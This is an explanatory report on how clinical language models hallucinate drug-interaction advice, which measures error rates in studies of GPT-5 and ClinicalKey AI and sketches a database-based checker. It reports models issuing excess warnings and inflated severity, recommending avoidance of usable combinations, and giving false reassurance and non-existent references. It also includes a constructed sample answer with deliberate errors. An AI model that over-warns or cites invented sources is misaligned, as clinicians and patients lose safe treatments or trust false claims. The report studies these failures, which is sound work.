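# Detecting hallucinated drug-interaction advice from clinical language models with reference interaction databases

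## What is a hallucinated drug-interaction claim?

A drug-drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or the blood level of another. The change can be trivial, and doctors sometimes use it deliberately, but it can also make a treatment fail or an ordinary dose toxic. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing et al., 2021) cites estimates that clinically important interaction events affect 5.3 to 14.3% of hospital inpatients and account for up to 231,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States.

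Pharmacists usually look up such pairs in an interaction database such as Lexidrug, Micromedex or DrugBank. These databases are curated and regularly updated, and they list a severity grade, a mechanism and advice for each drug pair. Clinicians and patients now also ask large language models about interactions. These models generate text from patterns learned in training, and one that answers medical questions is called a clinical language model. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true.

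A hallucinated drug-interaction claim reads fluently but is false or has no support in any authoritative source. False reassurance is an answer that denies or omits an interaction that matters for the patient. Software called a checker can catch some errors of both kinds by comparing the model's answer with an interaction database. A flag is the checker's internal mark that an answer has a problem.

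### Two ways for drugs to interact

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes another, raising or lowering the second drug's level. The cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin is a standard example. A protein called OATP1B1 carries it from the blood into the liver, where the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks it down. According to the prescriber decision table in *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin* (Malone, Horn and colleagues), the antibiotic clarithromycin inhibits both the protein and the enzyme. Simvastatin then builds up. Earlier studies cited in *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* (Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues, 2015) found that total exposure to simvastatin rose about tenfold and its peak level seven- to eightfold.

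Too much simvastatin injures muscle, causing pain, tenderness or weakness. The most severe form, rhabdomyolysis, can damage the kidneys and kill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2011) therefore lists clarithromycin as contraindicated with simvastatin, which means patients should not take the two together. Malone and colleagues suggest pausing the statin during the antibiotic course or switching to a statin that does not depend on CYP3A4. For atorvastatin, a closely related drug, they give the milder advice of limiting the dose to 20 mg a day and adding extra monitoring.

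In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the effects of two drugs add up in the body, with no change in blood levels needed. Anticoagulants such as warfarin slow clotting. Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen, hinder the platelets that plug a wound and injure the lining of the gut, as the review *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* describes. A Danish cohort study, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), followed 51,794 patients who took anticoagulants after a clot in a vein. They had 3.5 bleeds per 100 person-years while off NSAIDs and 6.3 while on them. After adjustment, the bleeding rate was 2.09 times as high with NSAIDs overall as without them, 1.79 times as high with ibuprofen and 4.10 times as high with naproxen.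 The study was observational, but the size and direction of the effect fit the mechanism.

### What a database entry contains

Databases differ in layout, and Hochheiser and colleagues proposed a common minimum. Their group of informaticians and interaction experts settled on ten items, seven of them compulsory. For warfarin with an NSAID the compulsory ones run roughly as follows:

- **Drugs involved:** warfarin and the NSAIDs, each as a coded list of products.
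- **Clinical consequence:** bleeding, including in the gut and the brain.
- **Seriousness:** serious, because a bleed can kill or disable.
- **Operational classification:** consider alternatives that are less likely to interact.
- **Mechanism:** the NSAID's effect on platelets adds to the anticoagulant's effect.
- **Modifying factors:** a history of ulcers, a stomach-protecting drug, or an NSAID that the patient applies as a gel.
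- **Evidence:** the studies for and against the interaction in humans.

The optional items are a recommended action (here, acetaminophen in place of the NSAID), how often patients receive the pair, and how often those patients are harmed. For many pairs nobody knows the last two numbers, and the group asks editors to write "unknown" in that case.

The list has no field for severity. Hochheiser and colleagues left it out deliberately and preferred a plain statement of what to do. Commercial databases do grade severity, though in practice their grades also amount to instructions. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes Lexidrug, defines five ratings:

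| Lexidrug rating | Action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | No known interaction | Data have not shown an interaction |
| B | No action needed | The drugs may interact, with little or no evidence of clinical concern |
| C | Monitor therapy | Clinically significant; benefits usually outweigh risks, given a monitoring plan |
| D | Consider therapy modification | Clinically significant; someone must weigh this patient's case and act, for example by changing a dose or a drug |
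| X | Avoid combination | Risks usually outweigh benefits |

Other publishers use the words minor, moderate and major, but their meanings vary between publishers. In Natural Medicines' *Stop-light Rating System*, "major" means that the patient should not use the combination. Elsevier's help page *What are Drug Interaction Severity Ratings?* describes a four-level scale with "contraindicated" at the top, so "major" is one level down and calls for a dose change, closer monitoring or considering another drug. A "major" rating from a model is therefore clear only if the reader knows which scale it refers to.

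The severity of an interaction differs from the strength of the evidence for it. Natural Medicines grades the evidence separately, and a grade of "likely" requires well-controlled human studies. A potentially lethal interaction can be supported by just a handful of case reports.

### Errors, field by field

Suppose a model writes that clarithromycin blocks the breakdown of simvastatin and can cause severe muscle damage, so the patient should pause the statin. That sentence contains a pair of drugs, a mechanism, a consequence and a piece of advice, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. The study *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* scored chatbots separately on spotting an interaction, adjusting the treatment, explaining the mechanism and citing real sources.

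Broader taxonomies are too coarse here. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, define hallucinations as responses that appear convincing but are factually incorrect, and they sort medical ones into thirteen types. One of these, "missed contraindication", takes in any answer that recommends a combination of interacting drugs. Sorting by database field gives eight errors (the examples are constructed):

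| Error | Example of a wrong answer | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Invented interaction | "Amoxicillin raises simvastatin to toxic levels." | The patient stops a useful drug or gets a second-choice antibiotic |
| False reassurance | "Naproxen is fine with warfarin." | The patient takes both and bleeds |
| Wrong drug | "Dasatinib, like imatinib, needs no precautions with proton pump inhibitors." | The acid-reducing drug cuts absorption of dasatinib, and the leukaemia treatment may fail |
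| Wrong severity | "Clarithromycin with simvastatin only needs monitoring." | Muscle damage begins before anyone acts |
| Wrong mechanism | "Ibuprofen is a risk with warfarin only because it raises warfarin levels." | A clinician takes a steady clotting test as an all-clear |
| Wrong management | "Halve the simvastatin dose during clarithromycin." | After a tenfold rise, half the dose still gives about five times the usual exposure |
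| Overstated evidence | "Trials prove that every antibiotic raises the risk from warfarin." | The patient goes without a suitable antibiotic on weak grounds |
| Invented citation | A plausible journal reference to a study that does not exist | No direct injury, but a false claim gains credit |

The wrong-drug example is based on a case from Hochheiser and colleagues, who used tyrosine kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, to illustrate an interaction that does not hold for a whole class. Imatinib needs no special precautions with proton pump inhibitors, but patients should combine dasatinib with them only if the benefit outweighs the risk. A model that generalises from one drug to the other can give a false alarm about imatinib or false reassurance about dasatinib.

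False reassurance leads most directly to injury, because it removes the one prompt that might have made someone look further. *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, 2023) describes a test in which researchers at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT whether the COVID-19 antiviral Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot indicated that no interaction had been reported, but taking the two together can lower blood pressure too much. Only eight of the chatbot's 39 answers in the test gave references, and all eight included references that do not exist. The model dates from 2022 and 2023 and is now several generations old, so the case illustrates the kind of error but is weak evidence of how often it happens today.

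Errors in the management field are subtler, because the rest of the answer is correct. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, asked five chatbots with internet access about taking the HIV drug rilpivirine with antacids, which reduce its absorption. One recommended a two-hour gap, but the hospital pharmacists' reference answer required four hours. The chatbot correctly identified the interacting drugs and the danger, but a patient who followed its advice might still have absorbed too little rilpivirine.

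Claims that misstate an interaction's severity can lead clinicians to avoid safe combinations or miss dangerous ones, as Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*. They built test items by attaching a false Lexidrug category to a genuine pair, for instance X where the database has C. The harm from avoiding a safe combination is slower and harder to trace, because nobody files an incident report when a drug is withheld over a supposed interaction.

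Clinicians do not always agree on how much an error matters. Farrow and colleagues inserted errors from their taxonomy into model answers to many kinds of medical questions. Two reviewers then compared each of the 117 altered answers with its original. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs.

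Readers can't easily notice these errors on their own. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* notes that users may accept fluent, coherent answers uncritically, particularly when they lack the expertise or time to verify them.

### Outdated, disputed and misapplied advice

Some wrong-looking answers have a different origin, and lumping them in with hallucinations makes them harder to fix.

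**Outdated knowledge** was once correct. Before June 2011, the US simvastatin label allowed up to 10 mg a day with gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. FDA then contraindicated the combination. A model that still gives the 10 mg limit has not made it up. FDA can also reverse a label change. The 2011 revision lowered the simvastatin limit for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, but FDA later restored it to 20 mg because no pharmacokinetic or trial data supported the cut, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Simvastatin label revised, again*.

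Researchers disagree on whether to call outdated advice hallucination. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* puts outdated facts in the first of its seven categories of medical hallucination. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gives outdated answers a separate, finer taxonomy, which distinguishes answers that keep the old guidance whole, answers that mix old and new guidance, and answers that get the strength of the new advice wrong. The label makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to whoever maintains the system, because a current source corrects an outdated answer, while a database that is itself out of date would fail to flag it.

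**Legitimate disagreement** arises when competent authorities interpret the evidence differently. FDA's 2011 table caps simvastatin at 10 mg a day with diltiazem, a heart and blood-pressure drug, while *simvastatin updated advice on drug interactions*, in the UK regulator's bulletin Drug Safety Update, allows 20 mg. An answer of "20 mg" is therefore correct under the UK guidance but wrong under FDA's. Commercial databases also often differ from one another.

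Studies of outcomes can disagree even where the pharmacology is settled. Mesgarpour and colleagues examined insurance records in one Austrian region and found 2,317 people who took clarithromycin and a statin together. Those on a statin that CYP3A4 breaks down were 2.11 times as likely to enter hospital or die within 30 days as people on clarithromycin alone, but the ratio fell to 1.02 after adjustment for age, diabetes, heart disease and other antibiotics. By contrast, a Canadian cohort study of older people, which they cite, found that hospital admissions for rhabdomyolysis were 2.17 times as frequent among those who took such a statin with clarithromycin or erythromycin as among those who took one with azithromycin, a related antibiotic.

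The Austrian result is less reassuring than it looks. The FDA puts hospital admissions for rhabdomyolysis at 4.9 per 100,000 simvastatin users a year. At that rate, 2,317 people followed for 30 days would produce about 0.01 cases. Even a hundredfold increase would produce roughly one, which would be undetectable among 206 admissions and deaths from all causes. The study provides some evidence of how often the combination causes severe harm in ordinary practice, but it gives no reason to drop the contraindication. A model that cited it for that purpose would be overstating the evidence.

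**Correct advice that does not fit the patient** is the hardest of these to detect from the text alone. Wolters Kluwer lists "dependencies" at the top of a Lexidrug entry. These are factors such as kidney function, genotype, dose or route that can raise the risk or eliminate the interaction. A warning about diclofenac with warfarin is correct for diclofenac tablets but much less pressing for a gel. Hochheiser and colleagues' sample entry suggests opioids as a substitute for NSAIDs in severe pain, which is reasonable in general but a poor idea for someone recovering from opioid addiction.

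Such misfits may be common. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) analysed 178 failures by a language-model system that reviewed British patients' medication, and classed 25 as factual and 153 as failures of contextual reasoning, such as not adjusting a protocol to the individual. The reviews covered medication safety as a whole, so the proportions may differ for interaction claims. But a database of drug pairs can only contradict statements about drugs, and most of the 153 contextual failures were not errors in such statements.

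### Precision, recall, specificity and kappa

Four numbers appear often in studies of models and of checkers. In an imaginary test, a checker screens 200 model answers, and pharmacists then decide which ones really contain an error.

| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the answer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Checker passes the answer | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

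**Precision**, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct (30 of 50, or 60%). **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the checker flags (30 of 40, or 75%). **Specificity** is the share of sound answers that the checker does not flag (140 of 160, or 87.5%). When a study tests a model directly, the arithmetic is the same, but "the model reports an interaction" replaces "the checker flags the answer".

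Precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. If the 40 errors were spread among 2,000 answers, a checker with the same recall and specificity would still find 30 of them but would also flag 245 sound answers, so its precision would drop to 11%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors will therefore overstate the checker's precision on ordinary traffic, where errors are rarer.

**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In the table, the checker and the pharmacists agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 0.85. Since the checker flags 25% of answers and the pharmacists find errors in 20%, chance alone would give 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is then 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 0.57. A checker that never flagged anything would agree with the pharmacists 80%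 of the time but have a kappa of zero. Huang and colleagues classify a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 as almost perfect. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.01 between Google's old Bard chatbot and the risk ratings of Lexicomp (now Lexidrug).

These figures depend on what counted as a positive. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with the interaction checker in UpToDate, a clinical reference work, and treated a D rating as positive and an X rating as negative. Its specificity therefore doesn't measure how often the model correctly raised no warning about harmless pairs. The paper also appears to swap two of its measures. By its own description of the cells, UpToDate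 rated 54 patients D and the model matched 44 of them, a recall of 81.5%, but the paper reports 81.5% as the positive predictive value and 69.8% as the sensitivity. The swap doesn't affect its kappa of 0.19, because kappa measures agreement without treating either rater as correct. Kappa suits this comparison, since Ceylan and colleagues regard UpToDate as a comparator and not as a definitive gold standard.

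## How often do language models get drug interactions wrong?

Published error rates range from about one in 20 answers to nine in 10 warnings, and both figures are for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The rates differ mostly because researchers asked the model different questions and counted different things as errors. The most detailed count comes from intensive care.

### ChatGPT-5 in intensive care

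Ceylan and colleagues took the drug lists of 101 adults in the intensive care units of a Turkish teaching hospital on one day in September 2025. The patients were taking a median of eight drugs. The team sent each patient's list to ChatGPT-5 with a fixed prompt that asked only for category D or X interactions. They then ran the same lists through UpToDate's interaction checker, which uses the same category letters as Lexidrug. ChatGPT-5 had no access to a database and no information on doses, kidney function, liver function or other illnesses.

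The model produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient. The table sets them against UpToDate's grade for the same pair of drugs.

| UpToDate's grade | ChatGPT-5 gave D | ChatGPT-5 gave X | Total | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction listed | 323 | 26 | 349 | 48% |
| B (no action needed) | 32 | 3 | 35 | 5% |
| C (monitor therapy) | 234 | 28 | 262 | 36% |
| D (consider therapy modification) | 41 | 18 | 59 | 8% |
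| X (avoid combination) | 9 | 12 | 21 | 3% |
| Total | 639 | 87 | 726 | 100% |

Only 80 alerts (11%) concerned pairs that UpToDate also placed in D or X. Another 297 (41%) concerned pairs that UpToDate grades B or C, which the model had been prompted to leave out. The largest group, 349 alerts (48%), concerned pairs with no entry in UpToDate, so it offers no support for those warnings, though a missing entry doesn't prove them false.

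If a D or X entry in UpToDate is the standard, the precision of the alerts was 11%. Ceylan and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 found 59 of the interactions that UpToDate placed in category D and missed 25, so it apparently caught about 70% of them. They don't report how many X interactions it missed, which makes overall recall harder to establish.

ChatGPT-5's grades had some value. Of the pairs it graded X (avoid), UpToDate rates 34% as D or X, compared with 8% of the pairs it graded D. The model also sometimes understated the risk, giving the milder D in nine of the 21 alerts about pairs that UpToDate rates X. A reader who acted only on the model's X alerts would have missed those nine and acted on 75 that UpToDate rates lower or does not list.

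The paper's much better-looking headline figures, 69.8% and 81.5% (apparently swapped), describe how the model sorted patients between D and X, not how well it detected interactions. They cover only the 84 patients for whom UpToDate found at least one D or X interaction, and a match doesn't require the same pair of drugs. UpToDate found no D or X interaction for the other 17 patients, but ChatGPT-5 issued at least one D or X alert for each of them.

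The paper also gives the median number of UpToDate interactions per patient as zero, which cannot be right if 84 of 101 patients had at least one. The table of alerts seems more reliable, because 726 alerts among 101 patients is 7.2 per patient, which matches the mean reported elsewhere in the paper. However, the data cover only one hospital on one day and rely on one reference database.

### Tests with few or no harmless combinations

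GPT-5 did far better in a test on invented surgical cases. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) asked the free version about 40 patients who were about to receive an anaesthetic or a painkiller on top of their usual drugs. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, generated the cases, and an anaesthesiologist reviewed them. The researchers checked the answers against Lexicomp and counted an answer as correct only if it covered every interaction in categories C, D and X and gave suitable advice.

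GPT-5 answered 39 of the 40 cases correctly on the first run and 37 on the second. Lee and colleagues combine the two runs into 76 of 80, a sensitivity of 95%. They describe the 80 as interactions, but the numbers are consistent with 40 cases answered twice.

All four failures were omissions. One answer left out Lexicomp's advice on changing the acid-reducing drug or the dose when a patient takes the antidepressant escitalopram with omeprazole. The others left out propofol's effect on heart rhythm, the combined blood-pressure drop from duloxetine and morphine, and fluoxetine's effect on the breakdown of methadone. No case failed on both runs, so the model evidently could produce the missing information but didn't always do so. A clinician who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is complete.

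The 95% figure does not measure false alarms. Every case contained a known interaction, and Lee and colleagues did not count extra warnings against the model, so software that warned about everything would not have scored lower for it. The cases also involved few drugs. Most of the published examples have two or three, which make one to three pairs, whereas eight drugs, the median in the intensive care study, make 28.

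*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) included cases that needed no action. Its 500 simulated patients were each having a wisdom tooth removed and taking a set of long-term drugs plus a painkiller, an antibiotic and a short steroid course. Five models each gave every case one letter on the A-to-X scale. Three oral surgeons, who could consult interaction references, agreed on the correct letter.

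GPT-5 flagged 98.0% of the cases that the surgeons graded D or X, but it also flagged 43% of the cases that needed no action (a specificity of 56.7%). DeepSeek-Chat raised no false alarms but missed 82% of the cases that required action. It still matched the surgeons' exact grade in 50.6% of cases, more than any other model, so choosing a model by overall agreement would have meant choosing one that missed most of the serious cases.

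When the references disagreed in this test, the surgeons used the more serious grade, which should have made an over-cautious model look better. Each case also received only one letter grade, so a model could be marked correct even if it flagged the wrong pair of drugs.

*A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* shows the same trade-off across a much wider range of models. It introduces PsiBench, a set of 492 hospital medication-safety scenarios. The experts who wrote them also laid the groundwork for a yearly test that more than 2,000 US hospitals use on their electronic ordering systems. In April 2026 the researchers ran 40 models from ten providers on every scenario, three times each. Sensitivity ranged from 81.4% to 100%, and specificity from 6.1% to 81.8%. The three models that caught every dangerous scenario had specificity below 25%.

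Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this failing, because 311 of the 492 scenarios in PsiBench call for an alert. A program that always issued one would be right 63% of the time, close to the 65.4% scored by the least accurate model. These results pool 11 kinds of medication-safety problem, so the figures for interactions alone could be better or worse.

### Inflated severity and evidence

In the intensive care study, ChatGPT-5 answered without retrieving any sources. ClinicalKey AI, which Elsevier sells to clinicians, retrieves passages from Elsevier's medical literature and writes its answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared ClinicalKey AI with Lexidrug on 280 drug pairs known to interact. The prompt covered each interaction's mechanism, severity, management, strength of evidence, onset and risk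 factors, as well as alternative drugs.

The two sources agreed on the mechanism for more than 99% of pairs, but the only possible answers were pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic. The comparison did not test whether ClinicalKey AI named the right enzyme or described the effect correctly.

Lexidrug and ClinicalKey AI differed on how to manage the interactions. Lexidrug recommended avoiding the combination for 110 pairs and modifying therapy for 108, while ClinicalKey AI recommended avoiding 174 pairs and modifying therapy for only 32. ClinicalKey AI also graded interactions as more severe. It rated almost none as "minor" and rated many of Lexidrug's "moderate" interactions as "major". Both recommended against combining statins with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, such as simvastatin with clarithromycin.

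The disagreement over management was greatest for tyrosine kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, taken with proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Proton pump inhibitors can cut the absorption of some tyrosine kinase inhibitors by 40 to 60%. ClinicalKey AI often recommended avoiding the combination and stopping the proton pump inhibitor. That advice follows from the pharmacology, but it can leave a patient with untreated stomach symptoms or on a less effective cancer drug.

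The two sources differed even more on the strength of evidence. ClinicalKey AI described the evidence as "high" for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% in Lexidrug. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that ClinicalKey AI treats a detailed article in a reputable journal as strong evidence even when the article describes only a few cases. A clinician who sees "avoid" next to "high evidence" has little reason to question the advice, even though Lexidrug did not rate the evidence as high for many of these pairs.

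ClinicalKey AI supplied more detail, naming alternative drugs for 278 pairs compared with Lexidrug's 150. But the researchers recorded only whether an alternative was present, not whether it was safe or suitable. The study provides good evidence of inflation in the severity, management and evidence fields, but it cannot show how often ClinicalKey AI invents an interaction, because all 280 pairs were known interactions.

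### Interactions that nobody asks about

All of these tests prompted the model to look for interactions. Patients and doctors often ask something else, such as which drug to take for a cough, and mention the patient's other medicines in passing.

To build the *RxSafeBench* test, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected drug interactions from medical websites and used a language model to write consultations in which the patient's other drugs come up. Each of the 1,380 interaction cases ends with a choice of three drugs. One is unrelated to the complaint, another treats it but interacts with something the patient takes, and the third treats it safely.

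The eight models scored an average of 28.2% on drug interactions. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 38.1% and was the only model to score above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 30.4%. The eight models did better on contraindications, such as an illness that rules out a drug, with an average of 44.2% and a best score of 59.3%.

A score below chance means that something was drawing the models towards a wrong option, most likely the drug that treats the complaint but interacts, although Zhao and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the models chose. The answer key may also contain errors, because it listed a drug as safe if the collected data showed no such interaction for it, and GPT-4, not a pharmacist, scored the cases for quality. In a 2024 study by Bull and Okaygoun, GPT-4 scored 79.7% on the prescription-review part of the UK Prescribing Safety Assessment, according to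 *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025). That exam is not specific to interactions, but the contrast is a reason not to read 28% as the rate at which models handle interactions correctly in practice.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) has a much stronger answer key, but its subject is broader. Its 100 core cases come from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and each has ten variants with details changed. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm of taking a wrong one or omitting a right one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. The current version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve sources before answering.

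Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model failed to mention a test, treatment or follow-up step that the patient needed. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models.

Part of that figure is due to the scoring. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The study does not report interactions separately, so the 80% can't be used as an estimate for them. Doing nothing also carried more potential harm than following advice from any of the language models.

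In a randomised part of the same study, 101 physicians worked through specialist-level cases, some with access to GPT-5.4. The model's help improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or the model's.

### Older models and newer ones

The first generation of chatbots mostly erred by missing interactions. The 2023 comparisons covered ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing AI and Bard, which newer models have since replaced. Lee and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Radha Krishnan and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-3.5 on the drugs of real hospital patients. Its sensitivity was 6 to 16% and its specificity was above 95%. In 2023, however, Juhi and colleagues found that ChatGPT recognised 39 of 40 common interacting pairs. Well-known pairs entered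 one at a time are evidently much easier for a chatbot to check than a patient's full drug list.

Ceylan and colleagues cite another early result, from Bischof and colleagues, in which ChatGPT found 80 interactions where conventional software found 280. Repeating a prompt produced inconsistent answers 90% of the time. GPT-5 instead flags too many interactions, with more than six times as many alerts as UpToDate had D and X interactions. These studies used different prompts and patients, so the newer model may not explain the whole change. DeepSeek-Chat's results from July 2025 show that some fairly recent models still flag too few interactions.

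*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small language models could tell if two drugs interact, using DrugBank as the reference. The 11 models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. On pairs of drugs that the researchers had held out of all training examples, the models' answers were close to random unless they first received extra training on DrugBank interactions.

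That training helped more with some interactions than with others. A model with one billion parameters detected 89% of pharmacokinetic interactions and 93% of pharmacodynamic ones when DrugBank records an enzyme, transporter or target that links the two drugs. Without such a link, it detected 40% and 62%. About two thirds of the interactions in the benchmark have no recorded link. Liang and colleagues note that their "negative" pairs have no recorded interaction but have not been proven harmless.

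A search in December 2026 found no test of that year's later models against an interaction database. The nearest evidence comes from broader tests:

- *TeleMedBench* (2026), which simulates online consultations, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 43 for medication decisions at its "high" setting, the lowest of its six scores for clinical decisions. Its score for diagnosis is 67. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 42 for medication, so the newer model brought almost no gain on this measure.
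- Isleyen and Aydemir (2026), in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, put 36 questions to ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Some concerned interactions, but two oral surgeons graded the answers without a database as the standard.
- Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, compared five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, using the official answers as the standard.

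The models with published drug-interaction scores are older than the ones clinicians and patients now use. Newer models may make fewer errors or a different mix of errors, so the figures for GPT-5 can't be assumed to apply to them.

### Which errors dominate

When the task is to check a drug list, over-warning is the commonest error and inflated severity comes close behind. The 726 alerts in the intensive care study divide up as follows:

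| ChatGPT-5's alert compared with UpToDate | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |
| Severity too high | 315 | 43% |
| Same severity | 53 | 7% |
| Severity too low | 9 | 1% |

The model missed 25 category D interactions and raised 664 alerts that UpToDate either did not support or graded lower, roughly 27 for each miss. Some of that excess comes from the study design, because the prompt asked for serious interactions and gave no patient details that could rule any out. But GPT-5 still over-warned in the oral-surgery cases, which included doses and, where relevant, cautions about the kidneys and liver. ClinicalKey AI, a different product tested with a different prompt, also overstated severity.

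In open consultations, the main problem is probably that models fail to mention interactions. The evidence on interactions specifically is thin, because *First, do NOHARM* measures medical advice as a whole and *RxSafeBench* relies on older models and a doubtful answer key. None of these studies tested the same model twice on the same patient cases, once with a request to check for interactions and once with an ordinary clinical question. That experiment would show how much the prompt alone shifts the errors from missed interactions to unnecessary warnings.

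Error counts are also a poor measure of harm. Most of the 664 excess alerts would each have taken a pharmacist a few minutes to review, while any one of the 25 missed interactions could have injured someone.

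## How does an automated check compare an answer with a database?

Ceylan and colleagues counted ChatGPT-5's errors by comparing each of its alerts with UpToDate's entry for the same two drugs. An automated checker makes the same comparison for one answer at a time. It can easily look up a pair of drugs, but it first has to turn a paragraph of advice into pairs it can look up, which is harder.

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, simvastatin, metoprolol (a beta blocker for high blood pressure) and omeprazole (a proton pump inhibitor). A doctor adds clarithromycin for a chest infection, and the patient asks a language model whether the five drugs are safe together. The model answers:

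> Clarithromycin can strengthen warfarin, so have your clotting test more often during the course. Simvastatin can also raise the test result a little, so keep up your regular checks. Never take omeprazole with warfarin. It also raises metoprolol to dangerous levels. Clarithromycin is fine with your simvastatin. Be careful with your blood pressure tablet too.

The first two sentences are correct. The next sentences contain an overstated severity (omeprazole with warfarin), an invented interaction (omeprazole with metoprolol) and a false reassurance (clarithromycin with simvastatin). The last sentence is too vague to check.

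### The algorithm

The checker needs the answer, the patient's medication list and an interaction database. It makes two passes. The claim check tests each interaction statement in the answer, and the medication-list check tests every pair of drugs the patient takes. The steps are the same whether or not the model consulted a database while writing the answer.

```
drugs = identify(medication list + any drug the answer recommends)
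M = empty set

# Claim check
for each claim in split(answer):
    extract its drugs, polarity, severity and advice
    if a drug has no match or the meaning is unclear:
        verdict = UNRESOLVED
        continue with the next claim
    for each pair in expand(the claim's drugs):
        if the claim is a warning: add the pair to M
        entry = database[pair]
        if there is no entry:             verdict = NOT FOUND
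        else if all stated fields agree:  verdict = SUPPORTED
        else:                             verdict = CONTRADICTED (name the field)

# Medication-list check
D = pairs of drugs that the database grades at or above a threshold
for each pair in D but not in M:
    flag a missed interaction
```

Polarity is the direction of the claim, either "interacts" or "safe together". M is the set of drug pairs the model warned about. D is the set of the patient's drug pairs that the database grades at or above a chosen severity.

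A claim is "supported" if the database entry agrees with every field the claim states, and "contradicted" if the entry disagrees with any of them. "Not found" means that the checker identified both drugs but the database has no entry for the pair. "Unresolved" means that the checker could not identify a drug or could not tell what the statement meant. Keeping "not found" and "unresolved" separate helps prevent a misspelt drug name from being mistaken for a hallucination.

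### Splitting the answer into claims

Each claim should cover one relationship between drugs. The first sentence of the example becomes a record with four fields: drugs (clarithromycin and warfarin), polarity ("interacts"), severity (not stated), and advice ("monitor"). "Never take omeprazole with warfarin" has no severity word, but the checker can code "never take" as the top severity grade, "avoid".

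The next sentence of the answer, "It also raises metoprolol to dangerous levels", is harder to code because it names only one drug. A program that splits the text at full stops loses the other drug, and one that takes "it" to mean warfarin looks up the wrong pair. The splitter therefore has to use the surrounding text to replace pronouns with the names they refer to before it separates the sentences.

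In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) checked computer-written hospital summaries against patients' records. They split 104 summaries into 3,786 single statements, about 36 per summary, and compared each one with statements from the record. They argue that comparing only treatments and outcomes would miss a wrong dose or date. Their module checks negation, numbers and timing with fixed rules and uses no language model for verification. It reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on patient records, but these figures don't measure its accuracy on drug interactions.

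### Matching drug names

Databases list drugs under identifiers, so the checker has to match the names that patients and models write to those identifiers. It does this with RxNorm, a standard list of drug names used across US health software, which gives each drug a code. The checker then compares the codes.

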